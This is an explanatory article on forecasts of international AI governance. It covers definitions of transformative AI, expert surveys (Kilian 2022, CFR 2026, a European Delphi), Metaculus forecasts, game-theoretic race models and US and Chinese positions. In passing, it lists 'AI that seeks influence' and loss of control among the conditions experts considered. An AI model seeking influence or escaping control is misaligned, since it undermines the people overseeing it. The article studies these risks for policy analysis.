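# Will international governance of AI be weak, capable or strong when transformative systems arrive?

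## The question and its three possible answers

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the rules, institutions and practices that states use jointly to steer or limit AI across borders. It can range from an annual meeting and a statement of shared hopes to a treaty with inspectors. Researchers have asked experts whether it will be weak, capable or strong once AI starts to change the world on a very large scale, but the question remains open. The answer depends on politics, on how large a change one has in mind, and on what one counts as governance.

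### Transformative AI

AI with effects of that size is usually called transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition covers any AI with such effects, whether or not it thinks like a person.

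Because this leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. The first is that AI can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that goes on to drive such a transition. The second is that AI can perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. The third is that an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons drives the transition itself. Weapons matter a good deal for relations between states because they could overturn the military balance without affecting most people's jobs.

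Other papers set different thresholds for transformative AI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, sets it at the replacement of humans in at least half of economically useful work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, sets a much higher threshold, requiring machines to do every economically valuable task better than people, without help. AI had not met that second threshold by September 2026.

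*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) found the existing definitions ambiguous and proposed three levels: narrowly transformative, transformative and radically transformative. Nuclear weapons were narrowly transformative, since they permanently changed war and diplomacy but did not spread through the economy. Electricity was transformative because it did spread through the economy, though it did not on its own change civilisation as the radically transformative industrial revolution did. At all three levels, the change is irreversible in practice.

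How we define transformative AI affects any forecast about governance. AI that can do half of all paid work will presumably arrive before AI that can do all of it, so a forecaster who uses the lower threshold will expect governments to have fewer years to prepare. Two people may therefore agree entirely about diplomacy and still give different answers. For questions about states, the best definition is a broad one, such as AI able to change economies, science or military power on the scale of an industrial revolution.

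### What states can build together

The lightest instrument is a declaration, in which governments state shared aims without accepting a legal duty to pursue them. Lawyers classify declarations, along with voluntary standards and guidelines, as soft law. A declaration can still be useful because critics can quote it when a government that signed it falls short. If the text is repeated often enough, it may also become a norm, a shared expectation about how states behave.

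An institution is a standing body with staff, a budget and a task, such as collecting evidence or drafting standards. It can exist without any power over its members. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, so a party that ignores it breaks the law, even if nobody can do much about it. A verified regime adds verification, which means checking, by inspection, measurement or technical means, that a party keeps its commitments. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a treaty without inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has them, and so does the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards system checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

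*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) splits the legal character of an international arrangement into obligation (how far the rules legally bind states), precision (how clearly the rules define the conduct they require) and delegation (how much authority states hand to third parties). An arrangement can be high on one and low on another, which is a reason not to rank arrangements on a single scale from declarations to inspectors. A treaty may, for example, bind its parties firmly to something so vague that no one could ever break it. Precision can also limit delegation, since a body with exact instructions has little left to decide. According to *The Concept of International Delegation*, precise rules point to a high level of legalization but possibly to a low level of delegation.

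### The survey question

In 2022, Kyle Kilian, then a graduate student working on AI risk, asked experts the question about governance as part of a much larger study. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) described the future of AI along 14 dimensions, from the speed of progress to the place where developers first build an advanced system, and combined the possible states of each into scenarios. International governance was one of these dimensions and had three possible states.

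Kilian let respondents choose between an online form, headed *Instructions*, and a spreadsheet called *AI Alternative Futures*. The definitions differ slightly between the form, the spreadsheet and the finished paper's appendix.

| Level | Form (*Instructions*) | Worksheet (*AI Alternative Futures*) | Paper (Kilian and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | "Weak": preparation stays reactive, as at the time of the survey, or cooperation falls and norms and institutions weaken | "Weak": collective action declines because of competition or conflict | "Weak": as on the form, with isolationism and conflict among the causes |
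| Middle | "Capable": norms grow stronger and institutions focused on AI consolidate | "Capable": a modest increase in norms and safety agreements | "Moderate": well-established norms on the proper use of AI and an agreed framework of safety standards |
| Highest | "Strong": safety regimes, multilateral agreements, and verification measures for states unwilling to sign | "Good": widespread norms, a safety regime and stronger institutions | "Strong": as on the form, plus an international AI safety body that coordinates efforts |

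Some of the differences are only in the labels, though "good" is an unfortunate label because it is a judgment rather than a description like "strong". Other differences are substantive. The middle level is a "modest increase" on the worksheet but a well-established set of norms in the paper, and a cautious respondent could easily think the first is likely but not the second. The worksheet's top level also includes no inspection.

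Respondents rated each level separately, from very unlikely to very likely, so one person could rate both capable and weak governance as likely. The form also gives two keys to these ratings, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent in one and 0 to 10 per cent in the other. In the discussion under the call for participants, also titled *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian conceded that the survey was "rather ambiguous". The call presents the project as a way of building scenarios rather than making predictions.

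### Where the scale blurs

Weak governance covers two different outcomes. Governments might carry on as they are and react to events, or they might withdraw from cooperation while the bodies they have built decay. The ratings don't distinguish respondents who expect stagnation from those who expect collapse. "The same as today" meant the same as in 2022, so any AI institution that governments have founded since then counts as growth, even if AI has advanced faster than the institution has.

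Strong governance has the opposite problem, because it requires several achievements at once: multilateral agreements, a safety regime with verification, and some action on the states that refuse to sign. Taken literally, the form applies verification to the states that refuse, which is odd, since inspectors ordinarily go where a government has agreed to admit them. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. An outsider can accept a duty in writing, and a rule can come to bind everyone through custom, but a treaty's members cannot vote to inspect a country that stayed out. They would need pressure or some other source of authority. Someone who expects a binding treaty with inspections for its members, and nothing for other states, has no obvious answer to choose.

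The question is also imprecise about timing. The form has "developed" in its heading but "deployed" in the explanation beneath it, and a company may finish a system long before releasing it. Kilian gave 2030 to 2100 as a frame of reference, then 2030 to 2070 a line later, and asked respondents not to treat 2070 as a cutoff.

People disagree about whether deployment is a date or a period of years. The industrial revolution took Britain about a century. AI may likewise transform different areas at different times, a possibility that Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) takes as its starting point. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, already regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities.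 If so, governments could see the early effects and still have time to build institutions in response. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sums up the contrary view, common among people who work on AI safety, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task) would transform the world very shortly after arriving. On that view, only the governance that exists beforehand would matter much. Whichever side is right, defining transformative AI by its effects means that one can confirm only afterwards that a change was as large as the industrial revolution.

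Asking about a fixed date avoids some of this. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), Brandt and Segal asked foreign-policy experts about 2035 on behalf of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. Respondents to CFR's *AI Global Order Survey* moved a slider between fully coherent governance, in which all major countries keep to common rules with enforcement mechanisms, and fully fragmented governance, in which each runs its own competing framework. The date is clear, but it isn't tied to what AI can do by then. The scale also measures coherence rather than strength. If every major country kept to the same undemanding rules and punished breaches, governance would be fully coherent but would limit very little.

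### Five tests

Because the labels leave out so much detail, it helps to ask narrower questions that an observer could answer at any date, even before transformative AI arrives. Five such questions cover most of the definitions.

One is whether states have accepted a binding obligation. Precision belongs here as well. A promise to develop AI responsibly is hard to break, whereas a duty to report every training run above a compute threshold is easy to break and easy to recognise as broken. (Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI, and a compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies.)

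It matters whether the rules cover the leading AI states, and a large number of signatures does not guarantee that they do. These are the countries whose developers build frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. At present they are mainly the United States and China.

Flow of information covers what governments regularly learn about each other's systems, such as reports on large training runs, results of safety tests, and warnings after an accident. Officials in direct contact can share this information without any legal duty to do so, but it may be false. Verification requires that someone other than the reporting state can check the report. Its strength depends on how much they can check, how often, and whether the state may refuse them.

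Enforcement concerns whether a breach has consequences, such as bad publicity, loss of access to chips and markets, or something harsher. For governance to be strong in Kilian's sense, staying outside the agreement must also have consequences.

Weak governance scores low on nearly all of these, or its scores are falling. Capable governance has working institutions, a moderate flow of information and the participation of the leading states, but no compulsory inspection. Strong governance needs high scores on all five, so it is a much more demanding forecast than the other two.

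A hypothetical treaty shows how far the marks can diverge. Suppose that in 2031 sixty states, not including the United States or China, ratify a treaty on large training runs. Each is legally bound to license any run above a compute threshold and to file monthly reports with a secretariat. Inspectors may enter any data centre on a member's territory with a day's notice. A member that cheats loses its share of a jointly owned computing centre.

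The treaty scores very well on obligation, information and verification, and its penalty has some force for members. It has a safety regime, a multilateral agreement and inspections, which is most of what the survey's definition of "strong" requires. But the developers of nearly all frontier models work outside it, and the penalty has no effect on the two states that matter most. Averaging the five marks would give a respectable but misleading total. Membership acts more like a multiplier, because high marks elsewhere apply to very little of the world's most capable AI if the leading states are absent.

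Even the highest rating would describe only the means available to states. A strong regime can fail if its members target the wrong danger or set a limit that is far too high, even when inspectors confirm that every party has respected it. Weak governance could coincide with a good outcome if developers were careful, if national laws were enough, or if the systems turned out easier to control than many people fear. In their survey, Kilian and colleagues asked separately how likely each level of governance was and how it would affect society and security if it came about. Seventy-nine people answered the questions on likelihood and 42 answered those on impact, which many experts found harder to judge.

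## What surveyed experts expect

Most of the foreign-policy experts who answered a 2026 survey expect AI governance to be fragmented in 2035, and forecasters think the United States and China are very unlikely to sign a treaty limiting AI this decade. The only survey that used the levels weak, capable and strong dates from 2022. Its respondents thought the three levels were almost equally likely, but that weak governance would do far more damage than the other two.

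### The 2022 survey

Kilian and colleagues first sought respondents at universities and research groups with programmes on AI risk, large technology companies with safety teams, and organisations that study threats to humanity's survival. They then added machine-learning researchers, who could judge the technical questions, and risk analysts, some of them in defence and intelligence, who knew more about geopolitics. Finally, they asked for volunteers on internet forums about AI alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend) and at conferences on existential risk. Such an appeal mostly reaches people who already follow the subject, and those who worry about AI may be the most willing to fill in a long questionnaire.

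Among respondents who rated their own knowledge of AI safety as basic, scores varied widely, while those who rated themselves intermediate or expert stayed closer to the average. The survey is also old for this field. The newest systems that Kilian and colleagues discuss are Google's PaLM, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DeepMind's Gato, all from 2022.

The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the three levels of governance and for two answers to a separate question about competition.

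| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Weak governance | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Moderate (capable) governance | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Strong governance | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| International cooperation | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AI arms race | 0.67 | 0.86 |

A high impact score evidently means disruption, since an arms race has one of the highest scores and cooperation one of the lowest. Strong governance scored 0.15, presumably because respondents expected it to leave society and security fairly stable. Weak governance scored 0.73, and the difference between the two is the survey's clearest result on governance, though it comes from only 42 people.

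The likelihood scores are much harder to tell apart. All three fall in the band labelled "even chance" on the form, and the highest is only 0.06 above the lowest. With 79 people answering on a five-point scale, that gap is too small to show which level they thought most likely.

Respondents thought an arms race much more likely than cooperation, yet they rated strong governance, which requires multilateral agreements, slightly above cooperation. These answers can be reconciled, because the survey described cooperation as an optimistic future in which governments treat AI as a global public good, and rivals can sign arms-control treaties without going that far. Another possible explanation is that respondents with no firm view of governance chose an answer near the middle.

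### How the scores became scenarios

Kilian and colleagues wanted the scores as raw material for general morphological analysis, a method for problems with many parts that nobody can measure on a common scale. The analyst divides the problem into dimensions, lists the possible conditions of each, and treats every combination as a candidate scenario. If the only dimensions were governance, with three conditions, and competition, with four, there would be twelve scenarios. The survey had ten dimensions with three conditions and four dimensions with four, which makes 3¹⁰ × 4⁴, or 15,116,544. (Kilian and colleagues speak of 47 conditions, but their table of scores lists 46.)

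Fifteen million scenarios are too many to read, so the next step, cross-consistency assessment, compares conditions two at a time and rules out pairs that contradict each other. For example, a transition that takes many decades hardly fits with advanced AI arriving in under 20 years. Ruling out that pair would remove about 1.26 million scenarios. A small group of specialists usually makes these judgements together, but Kilian and colleagues used a survey because they thought the subject too contested for one group to settle.

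They then averaged the two likelihood scores and the two impact scores for each of the 1,120 remaining pairs. They sorted the pairs with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar values into a number of groups chosen in advance. They chose four groups and wrote a scenario for each.

For example, the likelihood scores for weak governance and an arms race average (0.44 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.555, and their impact scores average 0.795. The 0.555 is not the chance of having both. Even if the original scores were probabilities, that chance could be at most 0.44, because two things cannot happen together more often than the less likely one happens at all. If the two were independent, the chance would be 0.44 × 0.67, or about 0.29. If arms races tend to weaken governance, as seems likely, it would be somewhere between 0.29 and 0.44.

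The discrepancy grows as a scenario includes more conditions. Fourteen conditions that each score 0.6 still average 0.6, but if those scores were independent probabilities, the chance of all fourteen coming true would be below one in a thousand. Averaging is a reasonable way to sort pairs into "likely and disruptive" or "unlikely and benign", which is all the method requires, but it cannot give the probability of a scenario.

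### Which conditions went together

Kilian and colleagues also examined which conditions had correlated scores. They drew a network linking the strongly correlated conditions, and an algorithm divided the conditions into two groups.

Weak governance was in the same group as an arms race, falling safety standards at AI companies, AI that seeks influence, transformative AI arriving in under 20 years, and a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within days or less. Moderate and strong governance were both in a second group, with international cooperation, better safety standards at companies, development by a coalition of states, and transformative AI arriving after more than 40 years.

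The two communities line up almost exactly with the impact scores. Every condition in the table of scores that the algorithm grouped with weak governance has an impact above 0.5, and nearly every one it grouped with strong governance has an impact below that. The algorithm may have done little more than separate the conditions respondents feared from those they did not. Haste and rivalry are plausible causes of weak governance, but correlations between people's ratings cannot show that one condition would cause another.

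### Why 0.44 is not a 44 per cent chance

Respondents chose verbal categories, such as "likely" or "even chance", and the published scores are averages of the corresponding numbers. These averages alone don't show how much respondents disagreed. An average of 0.44 for weak governance could mean that nearly everyone was undecided, or that one camp thought it very likely and a slightly larger camp thought it very unlikely.

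The three governance scores also add up to 1.36, so they can't be read as probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, which can't total more than 1. Dividing each score by the total gives roughly 32 per cent for weak governance, 36 for moderate and 32 for strong, but no respondent gave those percentages or had to trade one level off against another. The scores for advanced AI arriving in each of three periods likewise add up to 1.51, even though it can first arrive in only one of them.

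The scores show that in 2022 a group of interested people considered all three levels real possibilities. Kilian and colleagues did not intend the scores as forecasts, and they cite the poor record of past predictions about AI.

### Foreign-policy experts in 2026

Brandt and Segal received 362 responses to the CFR survey between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Of the respondents, 237 addressed every section, and nearly all the others stopped after the first two, which included the question about how coherent governance would be in 2035.

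Respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, used a slider that ran from 0 for fully coherent governance to 100 for fully fragmented governance. Brandt and Segal reverse the scale in their results, so lower numbers mean more fragmentation. On the reversed scale, the mean was 32 and the median 29. More than 80 per cent of responses were below 50, and 52 per cent were below 30.

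Respondents largely agreed about governance but were divided on who will be able to build frontier models. On that question, 46 per cent expected the ability to stay with two or three actors, 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens, and only 10 per cent gave a score between 40 and 60. Since fewer than one respondent in five gave governance a score of 50 or more, most people in both camps must have expected fragmentation, including most of those who thought there would be only two or three AI powers to agree on rules.

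Respondents also judged how each of seven events would change their estimates if it happened within three years. More than 70 per cent thought a binding international treaty would make governance more coherent, which is close to true by definition. It is more informative that over 70 per cent also expected greater coherence after a serious AI accident, while only 9 per cent expected little effect. If there were mass protests against AI, 44 per cent expected more coherence and 35 per cent expected little change. Fifty-three per cent thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment governance further.

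Brandt and Segal write in a shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, that more than 70 per cent of respondents consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. But respondents were asked only which way an accident would push governance. They did not have to say how likely an accident was or compare it with other triggers.

More respondents picked an agreement between the United States and China than any other route to a binding multilateral framework, and the European Union was also expected to be an important driver. But the question assumed that such a framework emerges by 2035. The answers therefore don't show whether respondents think one is likely, since someone who considers the idea hopeless could still name the United States and China as the only governments that could achieve it.

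CFR asked how likely it is that a binding multilateral treaty on frontier AI will be in force by 2035, with verification or enforcement that goes beyond voluntary reporting, as IAEA safeguards do. Such a treaty would be very close to strong governance. In discussing the results, Brandt and Segal focus on who might bring about a binding agreement and give no figure for the likelihood of such a treaty. The coherence score is a poor substitute because it does not measure how strict the rules are.

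The sample is heavily American. CFR emailed the survey to its own members and those of the Council of Councils, an international network of foreign-policy institutes. Of the 232 respondents who gave details about themselves, 84 per cent were based in North America, 5 per cent in Europe and 3 per cent (about seven people) in East Asia and the Pacific. More of them rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations (73 per cent) than with technical developments in AI (39 per cent).

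The respondents were also old, with 41 per cent aged 65 or over and 1 per cent under 35. Age mattered for at least one answer, since 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49 expected frontier capabilities to be concentrated, against 32 per cent of the oldest group. Brandt and Segal report no such breakdown for governance, so a younger sample might have answered that question differently too. Surveying CFR members is a sensible way to reach people who know how governments make treaties, but with about seven respondents from East Asia and the Pacific, the survey is a weak guide to what China would accept.

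### A small European panel

European experts were less pessimistic, or at least less united in their pessimism. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi in 2024, which they report in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, usually until they approach a consensus. A Policy Delphi uses similar rounds to bring out disagreements and policy options.

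Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions to take part in their survey. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 answered the second, for a total of 29 different people. Only two of the first-round respondents came from industry. The researchers let new people join in the second round and did not ask anyone to revise earlier answers, so the results are closer to two small linked surveys than to a panel's settled view.

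One item in the first round stated that by the end of the decade multilateral treaties or governance bodies would have established "robust instruments of global AI governance". The 22 respondents rated its probability from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). One person chose 1, seven chose 2, eight chose 3, five chose 4 and one chose 5. The average of about 2.9 is close enough to the midpoint to show that the group was undecided, but it cannot be converted into a percentage chance.

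The experts agreed far more on desirability, also rated from 1 to 5. Eighty-six per cent thought robust global governance desirable or very desirable. Ojanen and colleagues call the difference between the desirability and likelihood ratings a "desirability-probability gap" and conclude that experts regard the interventions they most want as the most improbable. That conclusion is too strong for robust global governance, because the panel thought severe restrictions on larger and more capable models were less likely, with only 9 per cent calling them likely. The panel did agree that governments would fall behind, and 81 per cent thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for them over the next ten years.

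The item's wording also makes it hard to tell whether the result points to weak, capable or strong governance. A treaty with inspectors would count as "robust", but a well-run body that only set standards might too, depending on how a respondent read the word. In the second round, the panel rated standards bodies and international agreements as more promising forums than multi-stakeholder cooperation through the United Nations, which some considered too slow.

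### Forecasting questions

Users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, give probabilities for events with a deadline, and the site combines them into a single figure. In June 2026 the combined forecast from 144 users was a 9 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. On a separate question, the combined forecast from 110 users was a 5 per cent chance that before 2030 the two countries would sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across nearly all mental tasks). The treaty forecast is lower despite its later deadline, which may be because forecasters think a formal treaty is harder to get than some other kind of agreement.

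Metaculus forecasters were more optimistic about new institutions. The Metaculus question *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* covers a new body with at least three members of the G7, the group of large advanced economies. In July 2026 its 86 forecasters put the chance at 35 per cent. The page lists American opposition as a factor against such a body and an AI disaster as a factor in favour, much as the CFR respondents would have expected. The body would count even if it had no power over its members and did not include China.

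Older forecasts were higher. On Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023), 69 forecasters gave an even chance in December 2024 that an agency to oversee transformative AI would exist before 2030, with a wide range of 20 to 65 per cent around that figure. An agency modelled on the IAEA seems no more likely than any new safety organisation with three G7 members, even with an extra year to found it. Either expectations fell between the two dates or forecasters in 2024 had a fairly loose idea of what would count.

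The figures for a treaty between the United States and China have varied even more. In January 2025, a Metaculus forecast gave 35 per cent for a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030, 59 per cent by 2035 and 71 per cent by 2040. Only 19 people had contributed. By July 2025, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* (2024) showed 19, 30 and 40 per cent for the same three years. A small number of forecasters or a slight difference in wording can easily produce a gap of that size, so the drop is weak evidence that hopes for a treaty collapsed within six months. Even the lower of these forecasts is well above the 5 and 9 per cent of June 2026, perhaps partly because monitoring AI development is a much lighter demand than limiting it.

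### Where the answers agree

Strong governance is not the leading expectation in any of these exercises. The CFR respondents and the forecasters come closest to ruling it out. The 2022 respondents ranked it last, but by a margin too small to matter, and the European panel was undecided about a goal that may have been easier to reach than strong governance. The more recent answers deserve more weight, though neither the CFR slider nor any of the forecasting questions covers all the parts of strong governance together.

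Respondents also want more governance than they expect to get. Only six of the 22 Europeans thought robust global governance was likely by 2030, while 86 per cent wanted it. Kilian's respondents thought weak governance would be far more disruptive than strong governance, but about as likely. Wishful thinking is therefore a poor explanation for the low expectations of 2026, although people who work on AI risk or regulation may be inclined to expect trouble because of their work.

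Respondents in all the surveys saw rivalry as the main obstacle to international governance, or close to it. Those surveyed in 2022 rated an arms race among the most likely conditions, and the European experts doubted that a perceived race would help global governance. CFR's respondents saw conflict between the United States and China as a cause of further fragmentation.

The surveys help much less in deciding between weak and capable governance. Forecasters think a new institution is more likely than a limit on AI development, which points towards capable governance, but one new organisation would not be enough to reach that level. The CFR result points towards weak governance only if fragmented governance is also weak. Someone who expected several active international AI bodies alongside rival national rules could have rated capable governance "likely" in 2022 and still set CFR's slider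 close to full fragmentation.

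## Why rivalry keeps governance weak

Two states can both rush to build advanced AI even though each would prefer that neither did, because each fears that the other will go ahead while it waits. How hard this is to overcome depends mainly on how much a state would gain by racing alone and how likely its rival is to notice in time.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states, Red and Blue, must each decide whether to hold back on AI or race. The payoffs are invented for illustration. Red's payoff comes first in each pair, and higher is better.

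| | Blue holds back | Blue races |
|---|---|---|
| **Red holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Red races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Blue holds back, Red gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If Blue races, Red gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Red therefore does better by racing whatever Blue does, and the same is true for Blue. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. This can happen even if neither state is aggressive or ignorant of the risks. Promises don't help, because a state that believes its rival's promise can still get 4 instead of 3 by breaking its own.

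Now suppose they agree to hold back and each has a probability p of detecting the other's cheating. A state that detects cheating starts racing too, which leaves both with 1. A cheater's expected payoff is then 4(1 − p) + p. Restraint holds if this is at most 3, so p must be at least 1/3, and inspectors could be good enough even if they missed most violations.

If the prize for racing alone is 10, perhaps because the winner would gain a lasting military advantage, the cheater expects 10(1 − p) + p, and the chance of detection, p, must be at least 7/9, or about 78 per cent, to deter cheating. With a prize of 100, it must be about 98 per cent. Governments therefore need better inspection the more transformative they expect AI to be.

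The required detection rate also depends on what happens to a cheater once caught. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer caught neglecting safety earns nothing, because nobody adopts its products. But a state that discovers a rival's cheating late may be unable to catch up, so the cheater keeps part of its lead. The table shows the lowest detection rate at which restraint holds in the illustration.

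| Prize for racing alone | Caught cheater gets 0 | Caught cheater gets 1 | Caught cheater gets 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 70% | 78% | 88% |

Even certain detection would not deter a cheater that could still expect a payoff of more than 3 after being caught. Inspectors therefore have to find violations early as well as often.

### When racing alone is dangerous

The problem becomes a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, if hurried development causes accidents that hurt everyone, including the state that hurried. Suppose a state that races alone now gets only 2. If Blue holds back, Red gets 3 by doing the same, so it has no reason to cheat and no inspector is necessary. But if Red expects Blue to race, it still prefers to race, because racing gets it 1 and holding back gets it 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends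 on what each state expects of the other.

How much Red must trust Blue depends on the payoffs. If Red thinks Blue will hold back with probability q, Red's expected payoff is 3q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so holding back is at least as good when q is 1/2 or more. If being left behind meant subjugation, with a payoff of −4 instead of 0, q would have to be at least 5/6. More powerful AI could increase both the fear of accidents, which favours restraint, and the fear of the rival, which undermines it.

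*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) ranks the outcomes in the same order, with mutual restraint best, followed by racing alone, mutual racing and holding back alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, and adds that no realistic commitment can change which option a state prefers when its survival is at stake. If so, inspections and penalties could not make states hold back in a true prisoner's dilemma, and restraint would depend on governments believing that racing is dangerous.

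*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses security. The formula has no term for a shared disaster because the paper treats strategic defeat as an immediate danger and loss of control as a more distant one. Whether the formula fits the race therefore depends on what governments fear most, which can't be settled mathematically.

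### What the published models assume

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, presents a model in which both kinds of game appear. In the model, exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The winner receives A and the other country receives B, and both lose c if either accelerates. If only one country accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is below one half.

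Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the gain exceeds c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than c, mutual restraint is stable. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4, accelerating alone gains 2, so mutual restraint is stable when c is above 2.

In this model, a race can still happen when the danger is greater. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will bear c whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too. That result depends on both countries bearing c. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developer that cuts corners, so it can deter that developer even when its competitors are reckless.

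Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result while still assuming that a disaster would hit both sides. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster begins when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, and it can grow as the gap widens. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing course alone) that their main analysis finds. At intermediate risk, racing and a slower pace can both be equilibria. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that pulls ahead has its own reasons to stop.

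Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But they assume that equal progress by both sides makes both better off, which fits firms selling products better than states concerned with relative military strength. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when developers hide new capabilities until deployment, because a developer that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Secret government projects would make this worse.

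Transparency has drawbacks in other models. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) found that more teams, more hostility between them and more information about each other could all increase the danger. In their model, teams choose a level of safety once, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond when they see a rival speed up. Information about a rival is much more useful for restraint if a state can act on it in time.

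Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad uncontrolled superintelligence must be for a state to prefer pausing to racing. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of this catastrophe. For two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that each will join a mutual pause if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. For a state to pause while its rival races, catastrophe must be about 8.9 times as bad.

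Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would probably put the cost well above both figures. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But public concern affects the game only if it changes what leaders do, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president facing an election may give short-term gains more weight than the country's long-term interest justifies.

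In this model, a state that is behind has more reason to race than the leader. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both are equally careful, the laggard joins a pause only if catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The leader has no reason to break a mutual pause, because the model assumes it keeps its 88 per cent chance. That is a strong assumption, since a real pause might give the laggard time to catch up.

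States also make these choices repeatedly, so a state that cheats now can lose its rival's cooperation later. When Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, this threat can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if, in the meantime, states do better when both are cautious than when both accelerate. The second condition is doubtful as long as faster development attracts more revenue and investment. The threat also weakens as AGI gets closer, because the game ends once a state develops it, and rivals can no longer punish that state. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, finds that including risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

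### What the two governments say

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Greek outlet Infocom reported that he favoured national independence and sovereignty over bureaucratic management. The same week, President Trump offered to lead an AI verification system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The administration was therefore willing to consider international verification for biological weapons but not international control of AI.

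The administration has since defended its refusal. In India in February 2026, Kratsios argued that bureaucracy and central control would hold back the adoption of AI, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said governments should focus more on AI's opportunities than on restricting it, IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

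Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, the day after Trump dismissed warnings of catastrophe in his General Assembly speech. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reported that Kratsios supported international dialogue but rejected a "global regulator". According to Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026), he said that the United States, as the leader, had already acted to keep the frontier safe, so there was no reason to pause development or add global structures. Xi Jinping's visit to Washington produced a hotline for AI incidents. Afterwards, The Irish Times quoted the reason Trump gave reporters for going no further: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

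Only that last argument, about the American lead, depends on rivalry. The objections based on sovereignty and innovation would apply even to a treaty that every state obeyed. So a government that objects to international authority as such might reject a treaty even if inspectors could detect every violation.

China takes the opposite position in public. In September 2025, its deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a central role for the UN. A year later, a foreign ministry spokesperson called for a global framework based on broad consensus and for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", as PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported. The spokesperson gave development and security equal emphasis.

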